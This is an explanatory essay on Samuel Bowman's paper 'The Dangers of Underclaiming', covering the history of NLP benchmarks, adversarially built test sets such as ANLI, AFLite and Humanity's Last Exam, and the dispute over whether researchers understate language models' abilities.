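# Samuel Bowman's "The Dangers of Underclaiming" and the dispute with skeptics of language models

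## The paper and the debate it entered

Samuel R. Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming* is a position paper about how researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language, describe the failures of their systems. Bowman, then a professor at New York University, presented it in Dublin in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. He argued that his colleagues, anxious not to exaggerate, often described the best systems as weaker than they were. He called this error underclaiming and argued that it does harm too. Many critics of the technology think that exaggeration is by far the greater danger, and the disagreement has outlasted the systems Bowman was writing about.

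### From one model per task to BERT and GPT-3

A language model is a system trained to predict text by assigning probabilities to the words that might come next or fill a gap. Researchers call the biggest ones large language models, or LLMs. They compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, and call the best-performing systems at a given date the state of the art. In natural language processing (NLP), that phrase can refer to quite different systems from one year to the next.

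In the mid-2010s researchers usually built a separate model for each task and trained it from scratch. Bowman's doctoral work at Stanford shows how laborious this was. He described it in Chris Potts's *Podcast episode* (2023), an interview by Potts, who was one of his two supervisors. Bowman wanted to find out whether neural networks could judge if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The best expert-made test had about a hundred examples. A larger collection had about 5,000 for training, but when its creators ran a competition on it, none of the top ten or so entries used a neural network, as Bowman remembered it. So he and his colleagues made their own dataset, SNLI, which had about 500,000 sentence pairs. They showed paid online workers a sentence and asked for three more, one of each kind, telling them to treat the sentences as captions for a photograph,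 which the workers never saw. The team's neural network, trained on this data, only tied with a more conventional statistical model.

Pretraining removed much of this labor. Developers first train a model on large amounts of unlabeled general text, then adapt it to a particular task. BERT, which Google released in the autumn of 2018, made this method standard. It learned by filling in words that its developers had hidden from it. A researcher could then fine-tune it by training it a little further on labeled examples. Bowman told Potts, roughly, that BERT picks up the grammar and meaning of English and some facts about the world during pretraining, and that fine-tuning for his old task mostly teaches it what the three labels mean.

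Scores then rose faster than the people who made the tests had expected. Bowman had helped to build GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks, and had worried that it might be too hard. One task used Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to ("The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big"). The first papers to report results on GLUE, including the BERT paper, left this task out and described it in a footnote as hopeless. Soon afterwards, better-trained models of much the same design began to solve it. Bowman and others released a harder successor, SuperGLUE, and according to Potts, progress on it was even faster.

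GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made even fine-tuning unnecessary for many purposes. A user could describe a task in ordinary words, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model would attempt it. Bowman illustrated the change by comparing how much training data benchmarks needed. SNLI needed half a million training examples before anyone could tell whether neural networks had the ability it tested, while most tasks in BIG-bench, a later collection, include no training examples.

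### Why researchers came to distrust good scores

Bowman was among those who questioned the rising scores. Nearly all of SNLI's sentences described everyday photographs, often of children or dogs at a beach or in a park, and he suspected that a system could do well by memorizing what tends to appear with common objects such as a Frisbee. His group therefore built a second dataset, MultiNLI, from ten kinds of text, including news articles and transcribed phone calls. Systems trained on five kinds and were tested on all ten. To his surprise, they did about as well on the unfamiliar kinds as on the familiar ones, and he told Potts that he still did not really know why.

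Other researchers found the weaknesses by writing items on which a shortcut would give the wrong answer. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang published a simple procedure for adding text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The added text fooled many of the leading systems but not people. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test of whether a model can follow an argument, on which BERT had scored close to humans. They traced its success to words that happened to go with the right answers, and once they spread those words evenly across right and wrong answers, its accuracy fell to chance. The same year, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen showed that models trained on MultiNLI relied heavily on shared words when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Such a model would tend to accept that "the doctor paid the actor" follows from "the doctor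 was paid by the actor", because every word of the first sentence appears in the second.

Bowman opened the first version of his paper, *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* (2021), with these three results, and he did not dispute them. He thought they had exposed real faults in how the field tested and reported its work. They had also prompted a series of proposals for more careful evaluation in 2020 and 2021, including one he wrote with George Dahl. He also granted that much of the pessimism was rational, since it is sensible to discount a new high score when earlier ones have repeatedly been followed by bad news.

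Bowman thought hype, meaning claims that systems are more capable than the evidence shows, was probably worst in company announcements and the press. He cited a 2017 headline in which the Huffington Post claimed that Facebook had shut down a robot after it invented its own language. He also found hype in the research literature. A prominent 2018 paper claimed that a machine translation system had reached parity with humans, and several later studies showed how far the result fell short of what most people would understand by "parity."

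Claims of this kind may lead operators to use systems where mistakes do serious harm, and may damage the field's credibility with its funders. Potts made up an example of the messages he gets from strangers. In it, someone is using his sentiment model, which was trained on movie reviews, to make predictions about job applications and wants help with the software. Potts admitted to a strong urge to answer such people with a flat no, even when that undersells what some other system could do for them.

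By the time Bowman wrote, that urge had become something like a professional norm. He told Potts that people in universities and the more academic company labs regarded overstating a system's abilities as deeply irresponsible, and as probable misconduct if done on purpose. They considered understating those abilities excusable, or even desirable, and he had occasionally heard colleagues say so outright. He thought the attitude was largely a reaction to hype from industry and from places like OpenAI.

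Some of the writers who argued against hype were well known by then. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, had devised the octopus test, a thought experiment about learning language from text alone. Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had called language models "stochastic parrots", and Deborah Raji had written on the limits of benchmarks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is another prominent skeptic. He was among those who objected when the journalist Casey Newton attacked AI skepticism, in a later quarrel that Stiefel recounts in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*.

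### What Bowman means by underclaiming

Bowman uses "underclaiming," a term he chose "for lack of a better" one, to describe published work that states or implies that state-of-the-art systems are less capable than they are. If enough papers do this, the research community can come to underestimate what models can do.

Bowman explains in a footnote that underclaiming often means disparaging existing methods, which will generally be someone else's, so the word should not be taken to mean modesty. Overclaiming, by contrast, usually means overstating how well one's *own* method or idea works. He is mainly concerned with researchers who write that current models cannot handle some feature of language and cite an experiment on an outdated model, rather than with those who are cautious about their own new systems. Most of his examples involve papers that cite old failures, or failures on tests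 designed to make a model fail.

Underclaiming about earlier methods may, like overclaiming, be a way for an author to praise his own work, though indirectly, because a new method looks better when its predecessors look bad.

Bowman told Potts that he had aimed the paper much more at how researchers talk to one another than at what they tell the press or the public. He agreed that false claims about what systems can do were common outside the field, and that they lead people into bad ideas such as hasty résumé screening, but he objected to fighting "bad science with bad science". He fully agreed with Potts's summary that the paper simply called for accurate reporting, with neither hype nor its opposite.

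### How the paper changed between 2021 and 2022

The first version appeared online in October 2021. In March 2022, Bowman gave the paper its new title for ACL and rewrote the abstract, but he kept the final sentence, in which he urges researchers to be careful about negative claims and promises some remedies.

| | October 2021 | ACL 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Why researchers play down the field's successes | They are trying not to reinforce hype | They are "often" responding to hype |
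| Harm in the present | Limits the ability to reduce short-term harms from deployed systems | Damages researchers' credibility, which can make present-day harms harder to reduce |
| Examples of that harm | None | Biased systems for content moderation or résumé screening |
| Harm in the future | Limits preparation for potentially enormous impacts | The same |

Both main changes follow criticism that Bowman had invited by posting the draft on an online forum for researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. One reader accepted his complaints about particular papers but doubted his explanation of them. The reader pointed out that academics undersell earlier work in many fields, including fields with no hype to manage. Some of the papers Bowman criticized cited an old failure to present a new system that would fix it, which would be an odd way to dampen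 expectations. Others had probably copied an out-of-date description.

Bowman largely conceded the point. An earlier draft had discussed such motives, but explaining them clearly would have taken much more space in a paper that was already long. He agreed that the hype explanation was a little too charitable and attributed implausible motives to some authors. The word "often" in the published abstract leaves room for other explanations. His concession weakens his account of why underclaiming happens, but not his examples, because a citation can mislead readers regardless of its author's motives.

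The new wording on present harm also began on the forum. A reader warned that the original sentence could look like a non sequitur, and that "short-term" might suggest Bowman thought the problem unimportant. Bowman posted a revision that attributed the harm to researchers' loss of credibility, and the ACL abstract uses it almost word for word.

### Purpose, backing and career

On the same forum, Bowman said he had written the paper to introduce ordinary NLP researchers to concerns about AI risk, a purpose that neither title reveals. By AI risk he meant the possibility that highly capable systems could do catastrophic damage. Conversations at conferences had persuaded him that a large majority of active researchers either did not know the arguments or did not see their relevance to language models. He therefore began with a debate those researchers already cared about, which explains the paper's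 rather odd structure. It starts with citation habits and later spends a whole section summarizing worries about advanced AI that, as Bowman noted there, the NLP literature rarely discussed. A reader can accept either the complaint about citations or the worries about AI without accepting the other.

Bowman's acknowledgments include people from different sides of the dispute. He thanked Raji and Jia, as well as people known for their work on AI risk, such as Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, for conversations that shaped the argument. Those who commented on drafts included Linzen, one of whose papers Bowman criticizes, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Funding came from Eric and Wendy Schmidt (on the recommendation of the Schmidt Futures program), Apple, and two US National Science Foundation grants.

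Bowman went to Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, shortly after the Dublin conference. His university page dates his leave from NYU to the summer of 2022, and the profile *Sam Bowman* on The Org, a third-party directory, gives June. He also led an Alignment Research Group at NYU from 2022 to 2024. On his personal homepage, he describes his present work as technical AI safety and his leave as long-term. According to the profile *Sam Bowman* from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, he leads a group at Anthropic that works on AI alignment and welfare, with a particular focus on evaluation. He wrote the paper as a full-time academic, but he was working at Anthropic by the time he defended it to Potts in February 2023.

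## Bowman's evidence: old failures and tests built to make models fail

Bowman builds his case mostly from citations. He looked for papers that mention a well-known failure and asked whether it supports what their authors say about the systems of their own day. Often the model was out of date, or the test had been built to defeat it. (He also criticizes the way researchers cite the octopus paper, but that dispute turns on what "meaning" is.)

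### The distracting sentences

Bowman's main example of an old failure is a 2017 experiment on SQuAD. Each SQuAD question comes with a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the answer is a string of words in that paragraph. Researchers score the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words. By the summer of 2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, doubted that the systems read almost as well as people. They suspected that a system could find many answers by looking for a sentence that shared words with the question.

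To check, they added to the end of each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program first swapped nouns and adjectives for their opposites and names for similar names, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign". It then picked a fake answer of the same general type as the real one, "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to make the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid online workers corrected the grammar, and three more workers threw out any sentence that was still ungrammatical or that conflicted with the true answer.

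Jia and Liang ran two versions of this test. In AddSent, they tried every approved sentence on a system, up to five per question, and counted its worst answer. In AddOneSent, they picked one approved sentence at random without consulting any system. Across sixteen published systems, the average score fell from 75 to 36 on AddSent. People's scores fell from 93 to 80 on AddSent, but only to 89 on AddOneSent. Jia and Liang thought much of people's larger fall on AddSent came from ordinary mistakes, because a different group of readers saw each version of a question, and with up to five groups, one was likely to get it wrong.

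Bowman compared ReasoNet, the best of those systems on the original questions, with two pretrained models that Zhou, Nie and colleagues tested in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020). The last row below adds Jia and Liang's scores for people.

| System | Year | Original SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
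| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| People | 2017 | 93 | 80 | 89 |

If every point short of 100 counts as error, the error on AddSent fell 49 percent, from 61 points for ReasoNet to 31 for XLNet. On AddOneSent it fell 54 percent, from 50 to 23. These figures fit Bowman's summary that progress through 2019 had already cut error rates in half. His summary may understate the progress, because Zhou and colleagues used the smaller versions of both newer models.

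The comparison may also be too generous. ReasoNet led on the original questions, but another system, Mnemonic Reader, was harder to fool, scoring 47 on AddSent and 56 on AddOneSent. Measured from those scores, the error fell by 42 percent on AddSent and 48 percent on AddOneSent. The scoring may also differ between the rows. Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 questions, while Zhou and colleagues list 3,560 for AddSent alone, which suggests that they counted altered versions of the same question separately. If they averaged the scores for those versions instead of taking the worst one, their models had an easier test.

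The newer models were also still easier to distract than people. One random sentence lowered XLNet's score by 12 points and people's by about 3. Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2019, when *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* described a training method that improved models' general performance but was not suited to defending them against sentences like these. The paper described how to achieve both as an open question.

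Bowman concluded that there was no reason to expect the failures of current systems to resemble those of 2017 in size or in kind. The table supports his claim about size, but it is weaker evidence for his claim about kind, because the same trick still worked on XLNet, though less often, and he knew of no results for any newer system.

### "Current deep learning systems"

Jia and Liang's paper remained widely cited long after the systems in it had fallen out of use. Bowman's leading example is Linzen's prize-winning position paper, *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020). Linzen cited Jia and Liang to support his claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike people, on cases that differ from their training data. But all sixteen systems in Jia and Liang's paper predate modern pretraining, so the result could not show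 how the systems of 2020 behaved.

Bowman's account of that sentence, however, omits a second study that Linzen cited in the same place. That study, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen himself, was about models that rely on shared words, and it did test BERT. Because BERT was about a year and a half old when Linzen's paper appeared, the evidence for his sentence is weaker than the word "current" suggests, but it is much stronger than Bowman's quotation suggests.

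Newer models also did considerably better on this second test, though they still showed the weakness. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. Zhou and colleagues trained several models ten times each and averaged the results. A model from before BERT scored 50 percent, and the smaller version of BERT scored 62. The larger version of RoBERTa, a 2019 model with much the same design as BERT and ten times the training data, scored 76.

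Their main finding was that when they retrained the same model and changed only the random numbers that training started from, its scores on ordinary test sets hardly moved, but its scores on some tests designed to diagnose weaknesses changed a lot, by as much as ten points on a test of numerical reasoning. A single published failure or recovery may therefore partly reflect chance in training.

The correction doesn't affect Linzen's larger argument. He wanted models that learn language as efficiently as people do, and he objected that the usual benchmarks ignored how much text a model had needed. T5, then the top system on SuperGLUE, had trained on about 130 billion words, by his estimate, whereas a person hears fewer than 100 million before adulthood. Better scores from a bigger model would not have resolved his objection. He also knew that scores were rising quickly, since he reported that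 T5 beat BERT by more than 20 points on SuperGLUE.

Bowman found similar statements in other highly cited papers from the same two years, and he names two of them. He says many of the papers citing Jia and Liang imply the same thing, but he gives no count. His examples show that the mistake occurred in prominent work, but he relies on his own judgment about how common it was.

### Three years behind

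He did try to measure how far published criticism trailed behind the models. He randomly sampled ten papers about pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a major NLP conference. None of the ten studied a model newer than the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper analyzing it was nearly three years. After his own paper was peer reviewed, he did a similar analysis of the late-2021 EMNLP, another large conference, and found a median gap of two years.

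A sample of ten papers is too small for precise estimates. Alone, it is consistent with anywhere from about a fifth to about four-fifths of such papers studying only BERT. None of the ten studied a newer model, but as many as a quarter of all the papers could have done so. The sample is still large enough to show that old models were the norm in that track. If half of the papers had studied models from after that summer, a random draw of ten would include none of them about once in a thousand tries.

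The sample measures delay, though, and is only indirect evidence of underclaiming. A paper that tests BERT and draws conclusions only about BERT has claimed nothing false, and Bowman does not say how many of the ten went further. He accepts that good analysis takes time and that researchers have an incentive to stay with older models, where they can be sure of reproducing known effects. But he worries that someone surveying the literature will find the successes of this year's best systems next to the weaknesses of an earlier generation. If the weaknesses are severe and the reader does not notice their age, the successes will be hard to believe.

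Bowman is less forgiving of the papers that tested only BERT. Newer models such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa had nearly the same design and worked with nearly the same code, so researchers should usually have been able to run the same analysis on them unchanged. To show what testing only BERT might have missed, he compares scores on SuperGLUE's Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that defeated the first systems on GLUE. BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, released in 2020, got 96 percent right.

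Another comparison of the same two model families shows that this case is extreme. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, which Bowman co-wrote, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained eighteen models on four standard datasets. On SNLI, where there was little room left to improve, the large versions of BERT and DeBERTa scored 91 and 93 percent. On Cosmos QA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, they scored 62 and 86 percent. An old failure may therefore have barely changed or almost disappeared, and the only way to find out is to run the newer model.

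### How a test can guarantee failure

Bowman's other main complaint is about adversarial data collection, in which researchers build a test entirely from examples that a particular model gets wrong. Typically, a paid worker types in an example, immediately sees the model's answer, and tries again until the model makes a mistake. The researchers reward the worker for finding these mistakes.

Suppose two models each answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. A researcher then makes a new test from only the 50 questions that the first model missed. The first model scores 0 percent on the new test, even though it hasn't changed and scored 95 percent on the full set.

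The second model's score depends on which questions it missed. If it shares 40 of the first model's errors, it answers 10 of the 50 questions correctly and scores 20 percent. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it should miss these questions at its usual rate of about 5 percent and score about 95 percent.

| Errors the second model shares with the first | Second model's score on the 50 questions |
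|---|---|
| All 50 | 0% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 2 or 3 (independent errors) | About 95% |
| None | 100% |

The second model is equally good in every row. Its score on the new test measures how much it resembles the first model, and models with similar designs and training data are likely to resemble each other. The new test can also rank a worse model above a better one. A model that got only 600 of the original questions right would score about 60 percent on the 50 if its errors were independent of the first model's. It would then beat a model that made 40 of the same mistakes as the first but far fewer mistakes overall.

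Bowman points out that this method would also work against people. Many language questions have no single right answer, so test makers often count as correct the answer that most of their workers chose. Even a careful reader will sometimes disagree with the majority, and would score zero on a test made up only of the questions where they did. He concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

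This objection does not apply in the same way to Jia and Liang's experiment, although they also called it adversarial. They began with an ordinary sample of questions and kept the ones that systems could still answer. A system that ignored the added sentence would not have scored lower. In AddOneSent, no system influenced which sentence they added. The scores are therefore some evidence of how easily a system can be distracted, and people's scores provide a comparison.

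### ANLI and AFLite

The best-known test of the kind Bowman objects to is ANLI, which Yixin Nie and colleagues published in 2020. It uses the same task as SNLI and MultiNLI. Workers wrote the examples in three rounds, trying to make BERT fail in the first and RoBERTa in the second and third. Before each later round, the researchers trained the model on the examples written so far.

Phang and colleagues trained a range of models on SNLI and MultiNLI only, then tested them on ANLI. With three possible answers, guessing gets about a third right. In the second and third rounds, only the largest DeBERTa models did better than that. RoBERTa, the model the workers had been trying to fool, scored well below chance, which is a strong sign that its score reflected how the researchers chose the examples.

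AFLite, the other procedure that Bowman discusses, removes the easy examples from an existing dataset, so nobody has to write new ones. Researchers use a model such as BERT to turn each example into a list of numbers. They then train many simple classifiers on random portions of the data and test them on the examples they weren't trained on. If enough classifiers get an example right, the researchers remove it. They repeat the process until few examples are left to remove. Bowman acknowledges that AFLite does not force the original model's score to zero, because the classifiers are weak, but he thinks it can still distort scores by any amount.

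Phang and colleagues tested this by filtering four datasets with each of their eighteen models. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45 percent on the version filtered with the strongest model. The ranking of the models also changed depending on which one the researchers used as the filter. A model nearly always dropped several places on a test filtered with that same model, and it never rose.

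They also looked at the examples left after filtering. Five people had labeled each example in the original SNLI and MultiNLI tests, and filtering with a stronger model left a larger share of examples on which those people had disagreed. Some of these may have been difficult, some ambiguous and some mislabeled; the study could not tell which. In any of these cases, a model can lose marks for an answer that a sensible person also gave. Bowman had described this danger for human test-takers, and it had now occurred in practice.

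### The charge against the stochastic parrots paper

Bowman samples papers that cite ANLI and again finds claims that the data cannot support. One team used the results to say that language models ignore negation, and another used them to show that numerical reasoning is difficult for models. Neither mentioned that ANLI's examples were chosen because a model got them wrong. If workers happened to find that negation was a good way to fool RoBERTa, the test would contain many failures on negation, however well RoBERTa handled it elsewhere.

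Bowman's most prominent target is the 2021 stochastic parrots paper by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors. According to him, they cited results on data filtered by AFLite as evidence that language models do not understand language. They described the filtering as "careful manipulation of the test data" to remove misleading cues. Bowman calls this misleading because it hides that the filtering selects for examples that models get wrong.

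Bowman has a point about AFLite. It removes examples that simple classifiers can predict, whether they contain a giveaway word or are easy for perfectly good reasons, and it cannot distinguish the two. A low score on the remaining examples therefore does not show that the model had been relying on giveaways. The parrots paper's description fits the work of Niven and Kao much better, because they identified the words that gave the answers away before balancing them.

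Still, AFLite's developers did intend it to remove biases from datasets, and they found that models trained on the filtered data did better on data from other sources. The parrots paper described this aim as if the method were guaranteed to achieve it. Removing this evidence does not affect the paper's theoretical reason for denying that language models understand language, because that reason does not depend on test scores.

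### What such tests are good for

In a talk titled *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman said adversarial collection was promising for gathering training data, studying how models behave, and comparing how robust a known set of models is. He called it "unfixably broken" only as a way to make benchmarks, and he agreed that it could still help test makers decide, at an earlier stage, which features of language to include.

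Tests built to make models fail are useful for finding weaknesses. A model that is right 95 percent of the time can still fail badly on some particular kind of sentence, and an ordinary test may contain hardly any sentences of that kind. People who are paid to look for failures will find them sooner. An operator who plans to rely on the model would want to know about these failures, even if they are rare on average. But the search cannot show how often they occur, because nobody recorded how many ordinary sentences the model got right.

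Bowman's published paper treats the question of whether adversarial tests can compare models as largely separate from his complaint about absolute scores. In the talk, he said that these tests cannot measure relative performance either, at least when a benchmark has to rank whatever systems come along. The evidence from Phang and colleagues is more mixed. ANLI was harder for every model they tried, but stronger models still tended to do better on it. On two common-sense datasets, filtering with AFLite changed the exact order of the models but left the stronger ones mostly ahead. On MultiNLI and SNLI, it narrowed the range of scores so much that a few examples could change a model's rank. These results did not surprise them much, because a test with only hard examples leads to more guessing, which makes rankings noisy.

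They advised researchers to test a wide range of models and never to judge how hard a test is by the performance of the model it was made to defeat. Their study did not include GPT-3, and its eighteen models included only two that workers had written examples against, too few to show how much collecting adversarial examples by hand distorts a ranking.

Bowman's preferred alternative is for researchers to decide what they want to measure, hire careful people to write a representative set of examples, and check each one thoroughly. He admitted that this is slow and dull. Pretraining has made it more practical, because a benchmark no longer has to supply a huge training set. Linzen had proposed something similar in 2020, with experts writing examples that capture how a competent reader should behave, without targeting any particular system's weaknesses. A model that fails such a test has failed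 at something the test's makers chose in advance to measure, and if a later model passes, nobody has to wonder whether it passed only because it differs from the earlier one.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Test makers still screen questions against models, because models keep getting full marks. The most ambitious example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. By then the best models scored above 90 percent on MMLU, an older exam-style benchmark, and the organizers wanted a test on which scores could still rise. Nearly a thousand contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for half a million dollars in prizes. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of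 the Psalms.

Before submitting a question, its author had to try it on a panel of leading models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were tested on every question, and two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, were tested on those without pictures. If a question called for an exact answer, every model tested had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one model could get it right, in case it had guessed. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed this test and went on to human reviewers, who chose the final set.

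Because the questions had been screened against models, the first published scores were bound to be low. The four models that had screened every question scored 2.7 percent (GPT-4o), 4.1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 4.6 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 8.0 (o1). They scored above zero partly because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Among models outside the screening panel, Grok 2 scored 3.0 percent, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 6.6 and DeepSeek-R1 8.5. The highest score was o3-mini's 13.4 percent, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were tested only on the questions without pictures.

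Phan and colleagues say that the scores are low "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small gains near zero. Yet they also present the scores as evidence of "a significant gap" between models and human experts. The scores can't measure the size of that gap, because the screening removed every question that the models could answer, with no comparable step for questions that experts could answer. Grok 2, which was not on the panel, also scored poorly. This suggests that the questions were hard for other models too, but Grok 2 might have made many of the same mistakes as the panel, like the second model in the example above.

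Later scores are easier to interpret because the way the organizers chose the questions matters less as new models move further from the ones on the panel. A rise from 10 percent to 50 would be hard to explain except by better answers. The organizers thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of 2025, so they can hardly have regarded the first results as showing a lasting limit.

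The top of the scale is also uncertain, because some of the official answers may be wrong. Reviewers did not have to check a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After several rounds of correction, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts still disagreed with the official answer on 15.4 percent of the public questions. The figure was about 18 percent for a sample from biology, chemistry and health, or 25 percent if one expert's disagreement was enough. Skarlinski and colleagues, at the research organization FutureHouse, had estimated that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong. Screening tends to make this problem worse, since any model that correctly answers a question with a wrong official answer will be marked wrong.

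The problem remained in September 2026, when *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reported on how newer models reason about the exam's physics questions. The study first had to remove some questions that had more than one defensible answer. For one question about how long a material lasts under repeated stress, the official solution assumes a maximum of ten million cycles. One million is an equally standard choice, but a model that made it would lose the mark.

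## Bowman's argument that underclaiming does harm

Bowman argues that outdated citations and tests built to defeat a model weaken the field of NLP, make it harder to limit the damage that today's systems do, and leave people less ready for more capable ones. He supports three of his argument's six premises with evidence and the other three only with plausible reasoning.

| | Premise | Support offered |
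|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers often state or imply that the best systems are less capable than they are. | Examples from papers, and two small samples showing how old the models under study were |
| 2 | A field that lets misleading claims stand wastes effort on problems it has already solved, and loses credibility with funders, reporters and industry. | Reasoning |
| 3 | Some systems are useful to the people who operate them and harmful to others. | Research on biased models and reports of systems in use |
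| 4 | An operator who sees a system work will distrust researchers who say it cannot, and will then ignore their accurate warnings about harm. | Reasoning |
| 5 | Systems will keep improving, and many of their biggest effects will come only once they work very well. | Research on how models improve with size, and expert forecasts |
| 6 | Preparing for those effects takes technical, social and governance work, which needs a true picture of what systems can do now and where they are heading. | Reasoning |

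Bowman concludes that underclaiming makes it harder to reduce present harms and to prepare for future ones. He therefore argues that researchers and reviewers should demand as much evidence for a negative claim as for a positive one. His evidence shows that misleading claims exist, that some systems do harm, and that systems are improving, but he relies on reasoning alone for every step from underclaiming to harm.

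### What he grants about hype

Bowman agrees that hype does harm. In his conclusion he calls inflated expectations an old problem in NLP that "remains a serious issue", and he objects only that attempts to avoid it often overshoot. His example of hype in the research literature is the 2018 claim of human parity in translation, in which a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. The team's raters judged the translations sentence by sentence, and their ratings showed no significant difference in how well the system and the professionals conveyed the meaning.

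Two other teams re-examined the claim the same year. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) noticed that some of the Chinese text in the test was itself translated from another language. When they used only text originally written in Chinese, they found evidence that the system had not reached parity. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human translations from the machine's.

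The other team suspected that raters had missed some errors because they never saw a whole document. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), they compared the same system's output with professional translations, using whole documents as well as single sentences. A later study, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), explains that a rater who sees sentences in random order cannot notice, for example, that a system has translated the same product name in two different ways. The study concluded that machine translation was still below the level of professionals, but it did not test today's systems.

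Hassan's team had a real result, since its raters could not tell the difference under those conditions, but it described that narrow result with a much broader word. Bowman finds the same fault in papers that present a failure from 2017 as a fact about "current" systems. He thinks peer review already catches a good deal of overclaiming, and he wants reviewers to scrutinize negative claims just as closely. But peer review doesn't cover company announcements and press coverage, where he thinks hype is probably worst.

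### Wasted work and lost credibility

The first harm to the field is wasted work, which Bowman said he had not considered until a reader of his draft suggested it. A doctoral student who reads that current models cannot cope with distracting sentences might work for a year on a remedy. If the newest models have mostly overcome the weakness, the student will have worked on a problem that hardly exists any more.

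Bowman does not estimate how much work researchers have wasted in this way, and his main example shows why an estimate would be difficult. By 2019, newer models made about half as many errors on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences as the best system of 2017. Anyone still working on the problem was therefore addressing one that was smaller than the literature implied but had not gone away.

Overclaiming can also misdirect research. Potts told Bowman that he winced when people casually said that models had "solved" part-of-speech tagging, the task of labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on, because such remarks affect what researchers choose to study. A student who wrongly believes a problem is solved will not work on it. The premise about wasted effort is a good reason to be accurate, but it gives no reason to think underclaiming wastes more work than overclaiming.

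By February 2023, Bowman had a more specific worry about credibility. He told Potts that people outside academia might come to think academic researchers were not interested in the progress others were making, and so stop taking even very capable academics seriously. The field might then split over whether models work. He said he was perhaps seeing this risk more clearly as he got closer to the industry. Potts felt that researchers were being taken very seriously at the time. Both were giving impressions, and Bowman's came partly from inside a company that builds language models.

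### A résumé screener that works

In the slides for his talk on adversarial tests, Bowman says that underclaiming backfires as a way to protect people from a system's biases. He acknowledges its appeal, since companies may decide not to use a system if researchers persuade them that it does not work. But he argues that operators who find they cannot trust researchers about what a system can do may not listen to their other concerns either.

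Bowman uses résumé screening as one of the examples in his abstract, and he cites a Reuters report on a hiring tool that Amazon had tried to build. Amazon's tool is a poor illustration of his point, because a researcher who told the company that it didn't work would have been right. According to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a reprint of the Reuters report, Amazon trained its models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon shut the project down when the results were almost random.

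His argument needs a screener that is both useful to its owner and unfair to applicants. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes one. The researchers used applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Their standard screener was a statistical model, not a language model. It learned from the company's past hiring which applicants were likely to get and accept an offer if interviewed. They also built a second screener that ranked applicants by the most optimistic reasonable estimate of their chances. If two applicants looked equally promising, it ranked the one with the less certain estimate higher, and it learned from the outcomes.

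| Who chooses the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Share of interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard screener | 32% | 4.2% |
| Screener that takes chances | 27% | 24.3% |

Suppose a company with these figures needs to hire 100 people. With human recruiters it must interview about 1,000 applicants, and with the standard screener only about 313. A researcher tells the hiring manager that software cannot really understand a résumé and that the company should stop using it. The manager sees that the screener has saved nearly 700 interviews and concludes that the researcher is wrong or exaggerating. The researcher then warns that the screener has cut the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half. This warning is true, but the manager already has a reason to discount it.

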